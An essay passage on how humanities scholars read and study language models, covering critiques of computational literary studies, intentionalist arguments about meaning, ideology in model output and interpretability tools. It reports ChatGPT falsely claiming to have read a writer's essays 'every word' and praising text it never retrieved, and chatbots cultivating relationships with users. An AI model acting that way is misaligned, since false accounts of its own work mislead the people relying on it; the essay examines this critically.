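Fish's objection would hold even if every count were correct, but Da (2019), in *The Computational Case against Computational Literary Studies*, challenges the counts themselves. Da reported technical problems and logical fallacies in published studies. Her central complaint is that the results are either obvious or unreliable. According to a passage quoted in ArtsJournal's *A Data Scientist Makes A Case Against Big Data Analysis Of Literature* (2019), she thinks scholars should not mistake a mechanical effect for an insight, or use statistics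 for something that a person could do faster and better by reading.

The replies varied. Schmidt (2019), in *A computational critique of a computational critique of computational critique*, calls Da's article a magic trick that depends on readers who don't know the methods. Martin Eve (2019), in *Digital ways of looking*, is more relaxed, since Da had named his work as exemplary for using only the statistics it needed and explaining how simple they were. Her article therefore didn't reject all counting. Jannidis (2019), in *On the perceived complexity of literature*, disputes her claim that nothing justifies simplifying literature so drastically. Underwood credits Da with making a numerical argument, whereas most earlier critics had followed Fish and called numbers useless. Da responds that she was objecting to weak arguments that no single discipline can judge.

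Her dilemma fits some of the research on prejudice. It is no surprise that a newspaper links obesity with ill health, and the more surprising result about "thin" might come from the word's other meanings. Van Loon and colleagues' comparison of American cities fits even better, because word frequency may explain it. Other results don't fit. Few people would have predicted that the word "diet" leans towards low status, or that narratives of the slave South place Black men closer to authority than white women. In both cases, the researchers retrained their models many times to check that the results were stable.

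At ten minutes an article, one person working full-time would need more than eight years to read Arseniev-Koehler and Foster's collection. A random sample of 300 articles would take little more than a week. It would miss rare patterns, but it would show whether "thin" usually describes a person and whether articles blame people for anorexia. Sampling at random also avoids the usual complaint that critics pick the passages that suit them.

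Bode thinks that the debate is stuck because both sides assume that computation is something separate from literature. In the studies above, the researchers certainly had to interpret at every stage, from choosing the word lists to naming the results. The two approaches still differ in what they use as evidence and in how they tend to go wrong:

| | Statistical models of text | Cultural criticism |
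|---|---|---|
| Unit of evidence | Counts of which words occur near which others | The wording of a particular passage |
| Scale | Thousands to billions of words | Usually a few works, because close reading is slow |
| Repeatability | Others can repeat the calculation if the researcher keeps the texts, code and settings | Others can reread the passage but may interpret it differently |
| Silence and irony | Word embeddings treat mockery and sincerity alike, and PPMI discards evidence that two words avoid each other; language models can recognise irony if the text gives enough clues | Critics can interpret both, but may see a meaningful silence wherever their theory predicts one |
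| Speaker and occasion | Researchers can compare groups of texts by date, place or author, but usually lose the setting of a single remark | Critics can consider who is speaking, to whom and why, as far as the text and other records show it |
| Characteristic error | Mistaking an effect of word frequency, topic or a second meaning for an attitude | Mistaking an unusual passage, or the critic's own expectations, for the attitude of a whole culture |

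## Can humanities methods reach what a language model represents?

The scholars who studied "wit", obesity and the narratives of the South all used a model as a tool for interpreting writing by people. A large language model also produces writing of its own, which a critic could read as closely as a novel. Some humanities scholars think this writing confirms what their disciplines have taught about language for decades. Others think it has no meaning to interpret, and that a critic is therefore mistaken to look for prejudice in it.

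### Text without an author

The case against reading such text goes back to "Against Theory", a 1982 essay by the literary critics Steven Knapp and Walter Benn Michaels. *Presence in Language Learning Models* (Katz, 2023) quotes the essay's central claim that "the meaning of a text is simply identical to the author's intended meaning". Critics had long disagreed about whether an author's intention is a good guide to what a text means. According to *Intention, Interpretation, and the Balance of Theory*, Knapp and Michaels thought there was no relation between intention and meaning to argue about, because they are the same thing.

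In Knapp and Michaels's best-known example, a walker on a beach finds a stanza of a poem in the sand, and then a wave washes up and leaves another stanza below it. Knapp and Michaels hold that if the sea made the marks by accident, they only look like words. The essay drew so many replies that Mitchell (1985) collected it in *Against Theory* with seven responses and a rejoinder. The debate resumed in June 2023, with chatbots in mind, in Critical Inquiry's forum *Again Theory* (2023). Katz writes there that, on Knapp and Michaels's view, ChatGPT's texts are not really texts, and anyone who takes them to mean something is under a delusion, though perhaps a harmless one.

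Some philosophers of language reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye imagine that Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Her listeners can see what it is and naturally take her to mean the cricket bat, yet most people would judge that what she said was false. Her intention, not the most natural interpretation, determined what "bat" meant. Now suppose a language model writes "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses." If the model has no intentions, there is no fact about whether "she" and "her" refer to Sita or Maya.

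Sun and colleagues asked whether Llama 3 was treating "black" as a colour or as a race, and showed that the two senses had different effects on what the model wrote. The intentionalist argument would rule out their question, since it holds that nobody meant either sense. An intentionalist can consistently reply that they found a cause and not a meaning, but someone studying prejudice needs to know the cause.

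Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, reject the argument itself. They think a sentence can have its ordinary meaning without any intention in the system that produced it, because human speech also depends on social conventions and mechanical processing. In a 2025 conversation they describe, the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays for a literary agent. It assured her that it was reading "every word" and praised lines she had not written. Her complaint that ChatGPT's claims were false makes sense only if its words had their usual meaning. Likewise, if a model writes that Orvians are lazy, a reader has to understand the sentence before objecting to it, and can call it meaningful without endorsing it.

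Intention still matters to what a critic can conclude. Morrison's reading of Hemingway concludes that he wished to keep a Black man silent, and a critic can't justifiably infer such a wish from a model's sentence without evidence that the model can have one. But many readings don't depend on a motive that the writer would recognise. Katz gives the example of a student whose real intention is to complete an assignment and get a decent grade. A teacher can show how the essay strings together academic-sounding commonplaces, and this may be the best reading of it, although the student would not agree that it describes what they meant. A critic can describe the commonplaces in a model's essay in the same way.

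Sometimes a person supplies the intention that a model's output lacks. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) argues that a model's output can't count as law by itself, but considers whether the intention of the model's builders or operators might be enough. It also describes the simpler case of a human author who uses the output as material. An employer who publishes a job advertisement written by a chatbot is such an author, so a critic can read the advertisement as the employer's.

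### Models of culture

Much of this debate responds to *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), by Emily Bender (who also proposed the octopus argument) and several colleagues. The paper defines meaning as something that individuals intentionally communicate to each other. Underwood (2021) replied in an essay he later revised as *Mapping the Latent Spaces of Culture*. He points out that historians find meaning in nursery rhymes, folktale motifs and ruins, none of which had a single author with a clear purpose. He argues that people who judge a language model as an imitation of a mind overlook its value as a representation of cultural practices, such as a style or a standard way of setting out an explanation.

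One of his examples is CLIP, a program from OpenAI that scores how well a caption fits a picture. Artists who used it to steer image generators found that adding "Unreal Engine" to a request made the picture look like a cartoon. Unreal Engine is software for making video games, and many game screenshots have its name in their captions. Someone who knew how people caption screenshots might have expected this effect, but no one would have expected it from the dictionary definition of "unreal".

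Underwood agrees that a company offering one model to the whole public must try not to amplify harmful biases. He thinks biased data usually gives historians a reason to train more models, each on a different period or group of publications, and to compare them. He also suggests a single model that could attach each statement to a date, a nationality or a place of publication.

Underwood (2023), in *The Empirical Triumph of Theory*, makes the bolder claim that language models seem to vindicate cultural theory's old thesis that language is a system that shapes what people can think, and not just a medium for expressing thoughts. He imagines a graduate student who falls asleep in 1982, wakes up in 2022 and sees the models as a triumph for theory. Saussure distinguished *langue*, the language system, from *parole*, its use on a particular occasion, and Underwood says that every prompt puts this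 distinction into practice. He finds it ironic that humanists trained on the French theorist Michel Foucault, who criticized the idea that discourse expresses a knowing subject, now side with *Stochastic Parrots*. Even Knapp and Michaels offer that paper doubtful support, because it treats intention as something words need in order to have meaning, while they deny that meaning and intention can ever be separate.

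The success of language models supports only part of Underwood's claim. It shows that text is regular enough for a program to learn to write fluently without a speaker's experience. It doesn't show that language shapes human thought, because a model trained on text has nothing else to learn from, while people also learn by looking and acting. Cultural theory also isn't the only possible explanation for the success, since Piantadosi and Hill explain it with a theory of concepts that doesn't draw on Foucault.

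Underwood adds a qualification about authorship. GPT-3 continued whatever text it received, but OpenAI trained ChatGPT to treat a prompt as an instruction from someone else. Underwood says that if authors were as dead as Barthes claimed, training models to predict the next word would have been enough. In practice, models do better when they can tell their own words from the user's.

### Reading output as ideology

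Leif Weatherby, a scholar of German at New York University, makes a more detailed case for structuralism in *Language Machines* (2025). He opposes what he calls "remainder humanism", which he explains in an interview with Robin Manley as the habit of granting that machines can do something while insisting that people do it "better or more truly". Each time machines improve, the remainder that people can defend shrinks. Weatherby thinks Bender falls into this habit when she makes the speaker's intention the essence of language, and Noam Chomsky when he says that language is really cognition. He thinks people who fear superintelligence also accept that humans and machines are in a contest, but they expect the machine to win and ask how we will live in the space that remains.

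Weatherby asks about language rather than intelligence. Like Saussure, he starts from the system of signs and treats reference to things as only one of its effects. Developers compress an enormous amount of text into a model, and a user's query samples from it. His evidence that this captures real language is that neither people nor software can consistently tell a model's writing from a person's. That inference is weak, because passing this test shows that a model reproduces the features people and software check, but not that it captures what gives language its meaning. Bunz (2026), in *On the Calculation of Meaning, or Doing Words without Things*, also compares language models with literary theory and concludes that the models' calculation of meaning differs fundamentally from ours, even where the results look alike.

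Weatherby's account of ideology is the part of his book most directly relevant to prejudice. He puts poetry, in which writers look for unusual combinations of words, at one end of a scale. At the other end he puts ideology, the clichés and stock phrases that people repeat without noticing. He calls a group of words that regularly appear together a "semantic package". A model learns which words belong to which package, so a critic could use its output to find out what the packages contain.

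Farrell (2025), in *Cultural theory was right about the death of the author*, quotes an example of how this might work. Weatherby asked a chatbot about *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, a famous work of 1940s social criticism by Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer, and got a fairly accurate answer. When he asked about a colleague's much less famous book on Adorno's circle and mathematics, the chatbot kept bringing up the idea that mathematics is "socially constructed", which is not the colleague's view. Weatherby guesses that the idea came from scholars in this field, who often say that mathematics is socially constructed, and from far-right authors who blame Adorno's circle for "cultural Marxism" and often accuse it of saying so. He concludes that language models "can be forensic with respect to ideology".

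The account is an ingenious guess, and Farrell fairly calls it somewhat speculative. The scholars' writing alone could explain the phrase, without any contribution from the far right. A researcher could test this by asking the chatbot about twenty other obscure books on the same circle of thinkers, half of them about mathematics, then counting how often "socially constructed" appears and checking whether words like "relativism" come with it. A better test would be to train a small model with and without the far-right texts, much as Brunet and colleagues removed newspaper articles from a corpus. Until somebody does this, the example shows how a critic might form a hypothesis about a model, but the hypothesis remains untested.

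Kirschenbaum (2025), in *Matthew Kirschenbaum reviews Language Machines*, notes that the book seems to assume Indo-European languages when it discusses language as a whole, and that its examples are all in English and German. This matters for stereotypes because a language's grammar affects how they show up in text. Turkish, which is not an Indo-European language, has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so a critic who wanted to know whether a writer pictured nurses as women would need evidence other than pronouns. An account of how language encodes ideology should be able to identify that evidence.

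In *Computation and its Connotations*, the philosopher Pete Wolfendale, writing as deontologistics, welcomes the book but thinks it neglects inference, which he considers the core of meaning. He separates what a word implies from its connotations. For example, "that's strange" and "that's queer" can imply the same things, but "queer" also brings other subjects to mind. Wolfendale argues that language models learn implication and connotation together, without distinguishing them, and speculates that the intermediate steps of reasoning models help separate the two.

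Apsel and Jones's experiments give this idea only limited support. Reasoning weakened social stereotypes in some models, but it did not weaken the unpleasant connotations of neutral words like "cause". If reasoning filtered out connotations in general, it should have weakened both.

A commenter on Farrell's post, who studied at Bologna when the Italian semiotician Umberto Eco worked there, raises a difficulty from within structuralism. The commenter recalls that Eco's early work treated signs as a code, like a signal that opens a dam when the water gets too high. Eco's later books are about "interpretive bets", because even simple sentences often can't be understood without guessing what somebody is trying to say. If that is right, structuralists had reason to bring speakers back into their theory long before developers trained chatbots to respond to speakers.

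### One answer, many answers and the vectors behind them

Weatherby's example uses a chatbot's answers about one book to draw conclusions about the model's training text. Whether such an inference is justified depends on whether the critic is reading a single answer, the range of answers a model gives to many prompts, or the vectors inside the model.

Close reading works well on a single answer. When Guinzburg asked how ChatGPT would know which of her essays were strongest, it replied that it would read them "the same way an editor or agent would". Stone and Stojnić observe that this reply describes a mind at work on her prose. Later it called an essay "stunning" without having retrieved it. Speakers normally use that word only for things they have experienced themselves, so the praise presupposed a reading that never took place. Counting positive words would not have revealed this.

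But a chatbot's answer is a weaker basis for generalising than a sentence in a novel. Hemingway could have revised "saw he had seen", but he kept it. A chatbot usually picks each word partly at random from the likely ones, so an equally odd phrase might never appear again. A reader can test Morrison's interpretation against the rest of the novel, but testing an interpretation of a chatbot's answer would mean comparing it with all the other answers the chatbot might have given. The prompt is also part of the evidence, since a user who asks for a portrait of a lazy Orvian has supplied the stereotype.

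To find out what is typical, a critic has to collect many answers. Suppose a model writes 200 stories set in a hospital. The critic can check who calls the nurse "she" and who gives the orders in each story. If a feature occurs in one story out of twenty, the critic has a 5% chance of seeing it in any particular story, but a 95% chance of seeing it at least once after reading 60. Reading many stories can also reveal what is missing from them, such as dialogue for the cleaners.

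Some faults are visible only across many answers. A 2025 study by Ryan Heuser, cited in *Computational Hermeneutics* (Kommers, Ahnert and colleagues, 2026), found that generative systems can collapse different perspectives into an idealised form, though any one of the resulting texts might look reasonable. But the critic still has to choose the prompts, and that choice can decide the result. Hofmann and colleagues used a method borrowed from sociolinguistics to find prejudice against dialect speakers that did not show up in answers to direct questions. Their work is the best example so far of using older scholarship on language and society to find something in a model.

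Vectors have no wording, so nobody can read them closely. A researcher first has to turn them into something legible, such as a list of similar words or a position between two opposites, and each method of doing so favours some features over others. Stine and Deitrick (2025), in *The Differential Meaning of Models*, therefore treat a measurement as an interpretation, and suggest bringing out a model's slant by comparing it with other models. For a set of words S, a representation R and a measure of distance d, they define the structure that a model gives to the words as the distances between all the pairs:

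f(S | R, d) = { d(R[sᵢ], R[sⱼ]) : sᵢ and sⱼ in S, i ≠ j }

The coordinates drop out, so two models with different numbers of dimensions become comparable. Here are invented distances for three words in two models:

| | nurse and she | nurse and doctor | she and doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Suppose "nurse" is closer to "she" than to "doctor" in one model, and the reverse is true in another. Neither model is simply correct, but a critic can try to explain the difference. Perhaps one developer used more fiction and the other more medical writing. Comparing the models can't show whether the difference affects anyone. To find that out, a researcher has to change the vectors or the prompt and see how the output changes.

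### Language models as critics

Other scholars want language models to do some of the interpreting. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (Kommers, Antoniak and colleagues, 2025) starts from thick description, an idea the anthropologist Clifford Geertz made famous. A thick description of conduct includes the context needed to understand it. The paper's example comes from Malinowski, whose "context of situation" Firth borrowed. People in the Trobriand Islands crossed dangerous seas in small boats to exchange necklaces and armbands that nobody wore. The voyages would look absurd in a record of the goods and their prices, but they make sense once one knows that the objects stood for achievement and social standing.

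Institutions mostly rely on thin descriptions, such as test scores or click counts, because these are easy to collect for millions of people. Kommers and colleagues propose that language models, working with human experts, could write thick descriptions on the same scale. They suggest starting with what social scientists call qualitative coding. For example, a researcher looking for signs of distress in social media posts writes a paragraph defining each sign and then scores each post from 0 to 3. A model would both write the definitions and apply them, and trained people would check a sample.

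They acknowledge that the same gesture can have several legitimate meanings, as a raised thumb does in different countries, and that how much something matters to people is a different question from what it means to them. The proposal has this second problem itself, because a score from 0 to 3 is again a thin description unless the reasons for it are recorded with it.

The paper states a position and contains no experiment. Kommers and colleagues cite early evidence that language models can distinguish innocent uses of a phrase from dog whistles, coded expressions that only some of the audience will recognise, which would help in finding prejudice. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, the study of 19 models described earlier, is less encouraging. It tested models on almost the same task that the proposal would give them. A model that labels African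 American English as aggressive will include that judgment in its thick description, where it may be harder to notice than in a score.

*Computational Hermeneutics*, by a larger group that includes Underwood and Bunz, is about how to evaluate such systems. It describes three problems that any interpreter faces: meaning depends on the situation, several interpretations can be valid at once, and ambiguity is sometimes worth keeping, as in a poem. Kommers and colleagues conclude that tests of AI should run over several exchanges, include the people who use the system, and take account of the culture in which they use it. They did not try any of this themselves, but they cite existing tests that do some of it. In one, researchers found that chatbots tried to build a relationship with the user only after several turns, which a single-prompt test would have missed.

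They also suggest that a language model carries out the hermeneutic circle, because it repeatedly adjusts its representation of each word to the rest of the text. The comparison is loose because, in most chatbots, a word's vectors can draw on the words before it but not on those after it. If an essay reveals at the end that an insult was a quotation, a human reader can go back and reinterpret the insult, but the model's vectors for it stay the same and only those for later words can reflect the correction.

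Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026) argue in *From annotation to reasoning* that scholars can reject bad interpretations of a text without agreeing on which valid one is best. Their example is a story by the Danish writer Karen Blixen, in which old Madam Bæk reaches Copenhagen after a hard winter journey. The narrator compares her arrival to entering the "new Jerusalem" of the Bible, then describes ordinary streets. The comparison may hint that she is close to death, or it may be a gentle joke about a practical woman inspecting heaven. A scholar who prefers one reading can still recognise that the text supports the other well.

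Hershcovich and colleagues propose that experts judge separately whether an interpretation contains errors such as invented quotations, how well the evidence supports it, and how plausible they find it. They would also raise objections to test whether the model revises its reading only when given a good reason, since a model that revises it after every objection isn't interpreting anything. Little-known works make a better test than famous ones, because a model may have memorised what critics wrote about the latter.

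This too is a proposal, and Hershcovich and colleagues say researchers still have to establish whether experts can make these judgements reliably. The related results they cite are mixed. In one study, automatic grading of summaries of nineteenth-century Scandinavian novels was less dependable for factual accuracy and for questions about the setting. In a small study of cases at the European Court of Human Rights, a model's predictions of the outcome were no more accurate when its analysis was fuller. So the length and organisation of an interpretation are not in themselves evidence that it is correct.

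Separating support from agreement would be just as useful when critics are interpreting the model itself. Two critics might disagree about whether 200 hospital stories belittle nurses but still agree that one of them had quoted accurately and dealt with the stories that didn't fit. That would partly answer Fish's complaint about unconstrained interpretation.

### Turning internal activity into words

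Interpretability researchers try to find out what a model represents by studying its internal activity directly, and some have hoped to explain all of its mechanisms. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that a complete account had proved difficult. Anthropic's interpretability team had more success translating internal activity into text. The company already bases some of its monitoring on such tools, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

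A translation of this kind would give critics wording, which they can't get from vectors, but they would still have to interpret it. If a model processes a tweet in African American English and a tool translates the model's activity as "the writer is uneducated", the phrase could be the model's own estimate of the writer, a prediction of what other people would say about the writer, or a trace of a stereotype that the model is about to reject. As with the essay about the Orvians, critics need context to tell these apart, and a short translation may leave it out.

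If the translator is also a language model, "uneducated" could come from the translator's own associations with the dialect and not from the activity it is translating. Hershcovich and colleagues warn that a model's explanation of an answer, however fluent, can differ from the computation that produced the answer. ChatGPT's account of how it read Guinzburg's essays is an extreme example.

An experiment can test a translation in a way that close reading cannot. Researchers can suppress the activity that the tool describes as "uneducated" and see whether the model then suggests better jobs for the writer. If nothing changes, the description was wrong or the activity didn't matter. If the suggestions improve, the activity contributed to the prejudice, but "uneducated" may still be a poor name for it. The activity might respond to any informal writing, or to signs that the writer is young. A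 critic or sociolinguist is well placed to think of such alternatives and find texts that separate them, such as formal prose by a Black author or slang from a white teenager.

### Could critics predict what a model has learned?

Most interpretations in this debate came after the results they explain. Weatherby, for example, saw the chatbot's mistake before he proposed a reason for it. A prediction would be better evidence that critics know something about models that other people don't, but none of the three proposals includes a test of one. Bailey and colleagues came close when they correctly predicted that gender stereotypes in word embeddings would be lopsided.

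For a proper test, critics could write down what they expect from a model they have never used, and other researchers could take the measurements. If the critics guessed the direction of 20 associations at random, they would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. But almost anyone would guess that a model links nurses with women, so the critics would also have to do better than ordinary readers and better than predictions based on a simple count of which words occur together.

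They would do best to choose associations that are easy to miss. Morrison's remark about Eddy suggests one. If novelists leave whiteness unstated, a model trained on their novels should do the same when someone asks it for stories about American families without mentioning race. It should describe some characters as Black and hardly any as white, even when other details show that most of the characters are white. Readers who had not heard the prediction could check it by marking every description of race in a few hundred stories.
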